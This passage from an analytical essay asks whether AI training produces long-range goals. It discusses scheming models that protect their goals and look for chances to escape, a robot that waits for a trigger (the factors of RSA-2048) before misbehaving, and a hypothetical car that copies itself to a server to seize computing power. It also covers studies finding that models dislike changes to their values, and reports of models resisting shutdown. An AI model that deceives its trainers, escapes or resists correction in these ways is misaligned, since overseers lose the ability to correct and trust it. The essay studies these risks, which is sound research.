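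This works only if the long-range goal leads the robot to give up points during training. In the original example it never did, so thousands of episodes would not have changed the robot's goal. Even when training stops the digging, the robot may have learned only not to dig channels near step 100, while still wanting the garden to outlast it in every other situation. The order of events also matters, because once the robot understands its training, it can avoid the penalty by watering to the end.

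Several other pressures might work against scheming. A schemer has to do extra reasoning, such as connecting its distant goal to its current task and watching for chances to escape. Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this a greater disadvantage by putting models under time pressure or making them reason in text that people can read. Training may also keep changing a schemer's goals despite its efforts to protect them. Carlsmith's personal estimate of the chance of scheming is about 25 per cent if developers use standard methods to train a somewhat better-than-human AI that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and works on varied, long real-world tasks. The chance that such an AI acquires some beyond-episode goal must be at least as high, because a schemer needs one, and could be higher, because an AI could have such a goal without scheming.

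The human case is relevant only to goals that arise naturally. People didn't come to care about posterity in order to satisfy natural selection and avoid being altered by it. So even a strong human precedent isn't evidence about whether an AI that understands its training would acquire long-range goals because they give it a reason to perform well.

Developers could look for such goals by offering the robot tempting opportunities. Matthew Graves, another commenter on Ngo's draft, described giving a simulated robot access to a simulated reward button and correcting it if it presses the button. As robots became more capable, developers could make the temptations more realistic. The method fails if a robot can distinguish the simulation from the real world. Graves mentioned RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. A robot might behave well until someone supplied them.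 Developers couldn't fake that signal without knowing the factors, so they would have to interfere with the robot's arithmetic instead.

### Short-range goals with long-range effects

An AI without beyond-episode goals could still do lasting damage. Carlsmith notes that a model whose only goal is a high score in the current episode might deceive people or even try to escape to achieve it, especially if the episode is long. The scorer would also tamper with its switch if that raised its score before step 100.

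Kokotajlo gave Ngo a more elaborate example, a self-driving car whose only goal is to reach Reno quickly, legally and with its passengers safe. The car reasons that it may be in a simulation whose makers could shorten the road. While waiting at a traffic light, it copies itself to an unprotected server. The copy's task is to seize computing power and offer the makers a deal, perhaps by building a powerful AI that shares their values. If there are no makers, the plan may harm humanity, but only after the car has arrived. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that the car's goal still seemed unbounded in one respect, since the car would go to any lengths for a slightly better chance of success. A car that ignored very unlikely opportunities wouldn't behave this way.

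Kokotajlo also doubted that people need vast ambitions to cause great harm. Europeans who conquered the Americas cared so little about the people they enslaved that a small profit was enough reason to do it. They didn't need to value cheaper cotton above almost everything else. Factory farms similarly exist because customers would rather pay four dollars for a pound of beef than seven. Ngo largely agreed and planned to revise his argument to allow for this. An AI indifferent to people could therefore be dangerous under any of the accounts of posterity, whether or not its goals outlast its training.

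Long-range work also doesn't necessarily require long-range goals. When Ngo wrote that people don't really want "myopic" AIs, which ignore the later results of their actions, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected. He agreed that AIs need to take actions with good long-term consequences, but thought developers could define an objective for the actions themselves that takes those consequences into account. In the garden, people might score each of the robot's plans immediately, based on how they expect the garden to look in ten years. A robot that wanted only a high score would dig the channel whenever people thought it wise, but so would a robot that had come to care about the garden itself, and people couldn't tell the two apart from the scores alone.

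## Whether human evolution is a guide to AI training

Natural selection, which is treated as a kind of training when people are compared with trained robots, works on genomes. A genome builds a brain, which then learns most of what it knows from one lifetime of experience. When a forager made a poor decision, natural selection could only make that forager's genes slightly rarer in the next generation. Gradient descent, by contrast, works directly on an AI's network, adjusting the weights (the numbers inside it) that produced a poor answer.

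### The case against the evolution analogy

Pope (2022), in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, concluded from this difference that AI researchers should study how individual people acquire their values. Evolution influences those values only by shaping how the brain learns and what it finds rewarding from birth. Anyone who knew both of these things about a person, and knew the person's upbringing, would learn nothing more about the person's values from evolutionary history. An AI's learning method, reward function and training data play much the same roles as a person's way of learning, inborn rewards and upbringing.

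There is also more evidence about human learning than about human evolution. Billions of people have grown up with slightly different brains in different surroundings, whereas the human species evolved only once. Psychologists can watch children learn, but nobody can measure what selection favoured in the ancestral environment. Pope estimated that human learning should supply about 60 per cent of our evidence about how an AI's values will relate to its training, and evolution about 4 per cent. The rest would come from sources such as economics and experiments on AI systems. He later gave those experiments much more weight.

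Pope added that evolution could not have made people want inclusive fitness, because no ancestor had the concept. Selection needs differences between individuals, and people who could not think about inclusive fitness could not differ in how much they cared about it. This argument is weaker for posterity, because ancestors could probably think about unborn grandchildren or a clan that would last for ever, and some may have cared about these more than others. Language models also have such concepts, even before anyone trains them to carry out tasks.

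Studying human learning doesn't make long-range goals seem unlikely. In Pope's example, someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and would not wipe them out if given enormous power. That wish has no obvious time limit. If an AI's values form the same way, they might also concern what happens after training ends, but they would at least resemble what the training rewarded.

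Several commenters thought 4 per cent was too low. One imagined a snake with human-level intelligence growing up among people. Despite its human upbringing, it would probably not have human values. Pope agreed, because the snake's inborn rewards would differ from ours, but explained that his percentages described how informative each kind of evidence is about AI, not where human values come from. Oliver Sourbut doubted whether learning within one lifetime could explain why people care so much about lineage, legacy and descendants. He thought social approval might explain it, but social norms are themselves subject to selection.

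### Separate training runs

AI researchers often describe contraception as a failure that appeared when humans left the environment that had trained them. Pope rejects this description in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023). Pope argues that a modern person's brain starts learning afresh in modern surroundings, so ancestral and modern people are the products of two separate training runs. A difference between them therefore doesn't show that a trained system will change its behaviour when its circumstances change.

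This also affects Ngo's argument about posterity. If a hunter cared about the next few winters and a modern engineer cares about the next ten thousand years, no single agent's goal has grown. The engineer learned from books and calendars that the hunter never saw. Better evidence for Ngo would be a person who already cares about "the future", discovers in middle age how long it could be, and then starts to care about all of it. That person's goal would have expanded along with a concept, as in Ngo's example of the person who discovers a million other tribes. Psychologists could look for this change by questioning people before and after a course in astronomy or geology.

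### Byrnes on reward functions

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, expects future AIs to be ruthless unless researchers find new ways to prevent it. Even so, he thinks the usual evolution analogy includes a step that AI training will lack. Evolution produced inborn drives such as hunger, which then shaped each person's desires over a lifetime. Programmers will be able to write an AI's reward function themselves, so only one step will separate their choices from what the AI wants. Byrnes thinks one step is probably better than two, but says nobody yet knows what reward function would produce a safe AI.

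Byrnes's argument applies to a kind of AI that he expects to replace language models, one that learns from rewards throughout its existence, as a brain does. To explain why such an AI might not absorb human concerns, he gives the example of Ahmed, who is queuing for ice cream. Someone watching Ahmed learns that queuing leads to ice cream, but that is a reason to queue only if they already want some. Most people also have an inborn wish to fit in, so watching others changes what they want as well as what they know. An AI without this wish could read every argument for protecting future generations and use it only to predict how people will behave. If Byrnes is right, the cultural explanation of human concern for posterity depends on social instincts that an AI won't have unless someone builds them in.

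Byrnes also thinks researchers worry too much about how goals extend to new situations in an AI that never stops learning. If such an AI does something new that turns out badly, its rewards soon correct it. He makes an exception for irreversible actions, where the correction comes too late. Acting for posterity is another exception, because someone who leaves money to a badly run charity never finds out and so can't learn to choose better. Similarly, the garden robot wouldn't learn from the results of a channel it dug just before stopping for good.

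### Whether we should want people to care about their genes

Writers on AI safety often treat it as alarming that people care so little about their genes. Ben Garfinkel has asked whether the opposite would be worse. If selection had produced people who cared only about preserving their genes, we might expect, by analogy, that training would produce AIs that cared only about preserving their own weights. Such an AI would have an obvious reason to resist retraining. Garfinkel argued that if we would find it more worrying that people cared only about their genes, we should not also be worried to find that they don't. He admitted that the argument felt slightly sophistical and that he wasn't sure he endorsed it.

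How well human evolution predicts the results of AI training depends heavily on what corresponds to a gene. If network weights do, the comparison is weak, because selection preserves successful genes while gradient descent keeps changing weights even in a successful network. An AI that protected its weights would therefore be working against its training. If inclusive fitness instead corresponds to whatever developers reward, any people devoted to their fitness would be a reassuring precedent, because they would suggest that an AI rewarded for being helpful might come to want to be helpful.

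Garfinkel found some reassurance in human attitudes to violence. Ancestors who attacked people at random often died or became outcasts, and most people now find it very hard to kill anyone. But the reluctance varies between people, gives way when the incentives are strong enough, and weakens with methods unlike any that ancestors used, such as a drone strike. He gave evolution a B-minus as evidence that rewarding peaceful behaviour would produce peaceful AIs. One reply was that training selects only for behaviour in the situations it covers and leaves behaviour elsewhere open. On this view, the human example adds very little to that point, because AI developers are trying to control the result and nobody was trying to control evolution's.

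Nora Belrose, a commenter on Pope's essay, thought people were fairly well aligned with what their inborn rewards encourage, such as sex, cooperation and avoiding death. Wei Dai replied that evolution had ended up with targets that were easy to reach. It also had millions or billions of attempts, and one bad attempt was unlikely to cause a global catastrophe. AI developers may have less room for mistakes.

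### Ngo's intermediate view and the time spans of training

In AXRP's podcast interview *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo said he expects gradient descent to resemble both evolution and learning in the brain. He thinks real systems will probably fall somewhere between an AI guided entirely by its reward function and one whose behaviour was shaped by rewards it no longer refers to. A later commenter on Pope's essay similarly suggested that a new stage of training, such as reinforcement learning, can change a model so much that the change resembles an evolutionary one.

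Natural selection also works much more slowly than learning in the brain. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* assumes, conservatively, that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in the 20-year generation that natural selection needs for one step.

| Process | What it changes | How often | Latest outcome it can reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genes | Once a generation | Effects on descendants, usually within a few generations |
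| Learning during life | Connections in the brain | At least twice a second | Something the person experiences before dying |
| Training a model to predict text | Weights | After each batch of text | The next word or part of a word in the text |
| Reinforcement learning | Weights | After a batch of attempts | Whatever the score for the episode takes into account |

If learning during life is the better comparison, almost any concern for posterity counts as a beyond-episode goal. Natural selection can favor a grandmother's gift that feeds her grandchildren after she dies, but those meals come too late for her brain to learn from them. She can learn only from what she experiences while alive, such as pleasure at their thanks or at the thought of the meals. So replacing evolution with human learning, as Pope recommends, broadens Ngo's precedent to include concern for one's own grandchildren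 as well as for strangers in the year 2500.

The broader precedent may still tell us little about an AI. Selection gave the grandmother's brain a readiness to love children, partly because of what such love achieves after the parent's death. An AI's reward function has no such history unless its developers deliberately imitate it. Ngo, however, doubts that short training will remain a protection. He told AXRP that a highly competent system must have been under some pressure to achieve things over long periods, and that he had seen no convincing way to apply that pressure without making the system care about distant results.

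He also pointed out that selection doesn't always produce the goals it could in theory reward. People have bred dogs for a long time, and a dog that took over the world would in some abstract sense do best, but breeding hasn't pushed dogs' motives in that direction.

### Early experiments on learned goals

In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed that an artificial agent could learn the wrong goal from correct rewards. They trained it on CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still jumped over obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the right-hand end. This was a real version of the maze with the red door. It shows that a learned goal can differ from the design objective in content, but not that it can extend further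 into the future, because the coin and the end of the level were both within the episode.

### Money now or money later

In more recent studies, researchers ask language models directly about time. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues tested 23 models on 500 descriptions of possible states of the world. They showed a model two descriptions, asked which it would prefer and allowed only the answer "A" or "B". They repeated each comparison with the order reversed, so a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

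The researchers then looked for a set of utilities, or numerical values, that would explain the answers. In their model, each outcome's utility varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ². The probability that a model prefers x to y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Larger models' answers fitted such utilities better. They also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples formed a cycle.

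Mazeika and colleagues tested how models value delayed rewards by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after a delay of 1 to 60 months. They used the answers to estimate how much delayed money a model valued the same as $1,000 now. The choices of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward delayed by time t is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, where k sets how steeply the value falls. An exponential curve, which reduces the value by the same proportion each year, fitted poorly. People's choices also tend to be hyperbolic.

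The two curves differ greatly over long periods. If both halve a reward's value after one year, the hyperbolic curve leaves 17 per cent after five years and the exponential curve leaves 3 per cent. After 500 years, the hyperbolic curve leaves 0.2 per cent and the exponential curve leaves practically nothing. Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models give considerable weight to the future. But the longest delay they tested was five years, and over that period a steep hyperbolic curve can discount rewards more than a gentle exponential one. They also left out models whose answers didn't produce a consistent curve.

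*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 27-question test of choices between smaller, earlier sums and larger, later ones. The models' discount rates were three to eight times lower than the human rate of about 0.013. On this test's scale, which measures delay in days, the human rate makes $100 due in 100 days worth about $43 today, while the models' rates make it worth about $70 to $86. Step-by-step reasoning made a model with 4 billion weights more impatient but one with 8 billion more patient.

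This apparent patience didn't always reflect an understanding of time. In 960 other questions, Rios-Sialer and colleagues offered $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline between one and five years away, so only the smaller sum could arrive in time. The main model, a small version of Qwen3, chose the larger sum about half the time, mostly because it responded to the order of the options. Among 29 other models, only leading commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose sensibly at least 95 per cent of the time. The researchers could also shift the small Qwen3 model's preference by adjusting its internal activity, which raised the relative odds of a long-term answer about 3.4 times.

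*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports less orderly results. A model that discounts the future consistently should be less willing to wait when the delay is longer and more willing when the reward for waiting is larger. Most of the models tested, including several that reason before answering, did not show this pattern.

Even consistent answers would be weak evidence that a model cares about posterity. The model won't receive the money or have to wait for it, and people can be patient with their own savings without caring who lives after them. A better test would check whether a model gives up part of its score on a current task to improve something after the task ends.

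### Preferences about their own continuation

Mazeika and colleagues also compared the value that models placed on different people and on AIs. They fitted the formula U = a ln N + b, where U is utility and N is the quantity of some good, and used it to calculate how much of one good a model would exchange for another. GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The comparison used quality-adjusted life years, a measure economists developed for human patients. It isn't clear what a year of good health would mean for GPT-4o, so the result is hard to interpret as a wish to survive.

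Mazeika and colleagues also ran a test that resembles Hamilton's rule. They described outcomes in which an AI makes copies that are more or less similar to itself, then gave each outcome a "fitness" score by multiplying relatedness by reproductive benefit. This corresponds to rb in Hamilton's rule, without the cost c. The scores correlated moderately with the models' preferences, above 0.5 for some models. A correlation of 0.5 means that fitness scores account for about a quarter of the variation in preferences. The researchers call this part of their work preliminary.

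Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models view changes to their own values. Suppose a model gives one outcome a utility of 2 and another a utility of −1. The researchers would describe a future in which the model's preference is reversed, and score the severity of the change as 3, the difference between the two utilities. Larger models tended to dislike severe changes more. A model could dislike such changes without fearing death or wishing for symbolic immortality, for the same reason that a robot gardener might protect its goal. They caution that their results don't show that current models actively resist such changes.

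### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Answers to such questions matter less if they don't guide what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues tested this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum. The largest models chose the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This suggests some connection between a model's answers and what it does, but naming a painting in a reply is still far from acting on a preference when that means giving something up.

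Later work supports the finding that models answer consistently, but not the assumption that their answers predict what they do. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with seven newer models on four topics, including religion and public policy. The estimated utilities predicted about 94 per cent of the choices set aside for testing, but the study also reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) asked models to choose actions with uncertain results. Preferences inferred from those choices described the models' later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did.

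Consistency may also depend on how researchers ask. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), questionnaires designed for people gave different results when researchers changed the language or order of the questions. The utilities in *Utility Engineering* remained stable when researchers translated or rephrased the questions, but *LLMs Contain Multitudes* argues that the setting in which people use a model can still change its preferences.

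*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in models' judgments of what someone else would want. If a model says that a person would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also say that $10 would make up for exchanging the first for the second. The study found that no single set of utilities could faithfully summarise such judgments. It doesn't concern models' own preferences, but it shows that consistent choices between pairs don't guarantee consistent amounts, which exchange rates and discount rates both depend on.

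Researchers have also reported that some models resist being shut down, but ambiguous instructions about whether to finish the task or accept the shutdown may explain at least some of these cases.

### Imitation of human concern

Language models first learn to predict human writing, so they can produce fluent statements about death and legacy without any training in planning. A model's statement that it wants to continue may only imitate what a person, or a fictional machine, would say in its place.

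Byrnes contrasts the way language models learn from text with human imitation. A teenager who admires a skateboarder may take up skateboarding, and one who despises the skateboarder may avoid it, because people copy what they want to copy. Training on text makes a model write as people write, whether or not it wants anything. In a partly invented example, Byrnes supposes that an untrained network has a 1 in 10⁵⁰ chance of producing a difficult proof. Learning to predict text raises this to 1 in 1,000, a factor of 10⁴⁷, and later reinforcement learning raises it to 30 per cent, a factor of 300. Byrnes therefore thinks that most of what current language models do comes from human text, though he expects this to change if developers rely more on reinforcement learning.

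Imitation could explain many of the survey results. Economics textbooks describe hyperbolic discounting, and personal finance columns recommend patience, which might be why models discount future money hyperbolically, as people do, but less steeply. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar preferences, which they suggest is because developers train them on overlapping text. They argue that the models' orderly preferences go beyond repeating biases in the training data. But human writers also have fairly orderly preferences, so a model that imitated one of them well would give orderly answers too.

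An imitated goal could still be harmful, because a model playing a character who is desperate to survive could use its tools as that character would. Belrose proposed training AIs to copy the human thinking that produces long-range goals, as a way of deliberately giving them such goals. But if models acquire concern for the future by copying people, that would show only that a goal people already have can pass to a machine. It wouldn't be independent evidence for Ngo's argument that goals learned on short tasks tend to grow.

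### An experiment to separate imitation from planning

Researchers know far more about a language model's training than about the lives of ancestral humans, and they can change that training. Training two copies of a model on different text would show whether the text matters, but separating the effects of imitation and planning would take four versions. Two would learn from ordinary text, and two from text without discussions of death, legacy, future generations or machines that want to survive. One model from each pair would then practise planning on short tasks, and its score would not depend on anything that happened after a task ended. All four would then be given a simple choice between finishing the current task well and improving something that would last after they stopped.

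| Text | Planning practice | Imitation alone is enough | Planning alone is enough | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | Long-range choice | Short-range choice | Short-range choice |
| Ordinary | Yes | Long-range choice | Long-range choice | Long-range choice |
| Filtered | No | Short-range choice | Short-range choice | Short-range choice |
| Filtered | Yes | Short-range choice | Long-range choice | Short-range choice |

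Most studies of existing models resemble the second row, where all three explanations predict the same result. The most useful comparison is between a model trained on ordinary text but never trained to plan and one trained to plan using filtered text.

Filtering death and inheritance out of the training data would be difficult, because they appear in novels, histories, legal documents and arithmetic problems. Removing every mention might also leave a model unable to understand the choice in its last task. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by inventing a world with goals no one has written about, such as keeping purple tiles next to square ones. A model that imitates people might show concern for grandchildren or its own reputation but none for the tiles. If practice at planning had extended a model's goals beyond its last task, that model should give up points in the task to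 keep the tiles in order after it stopped.
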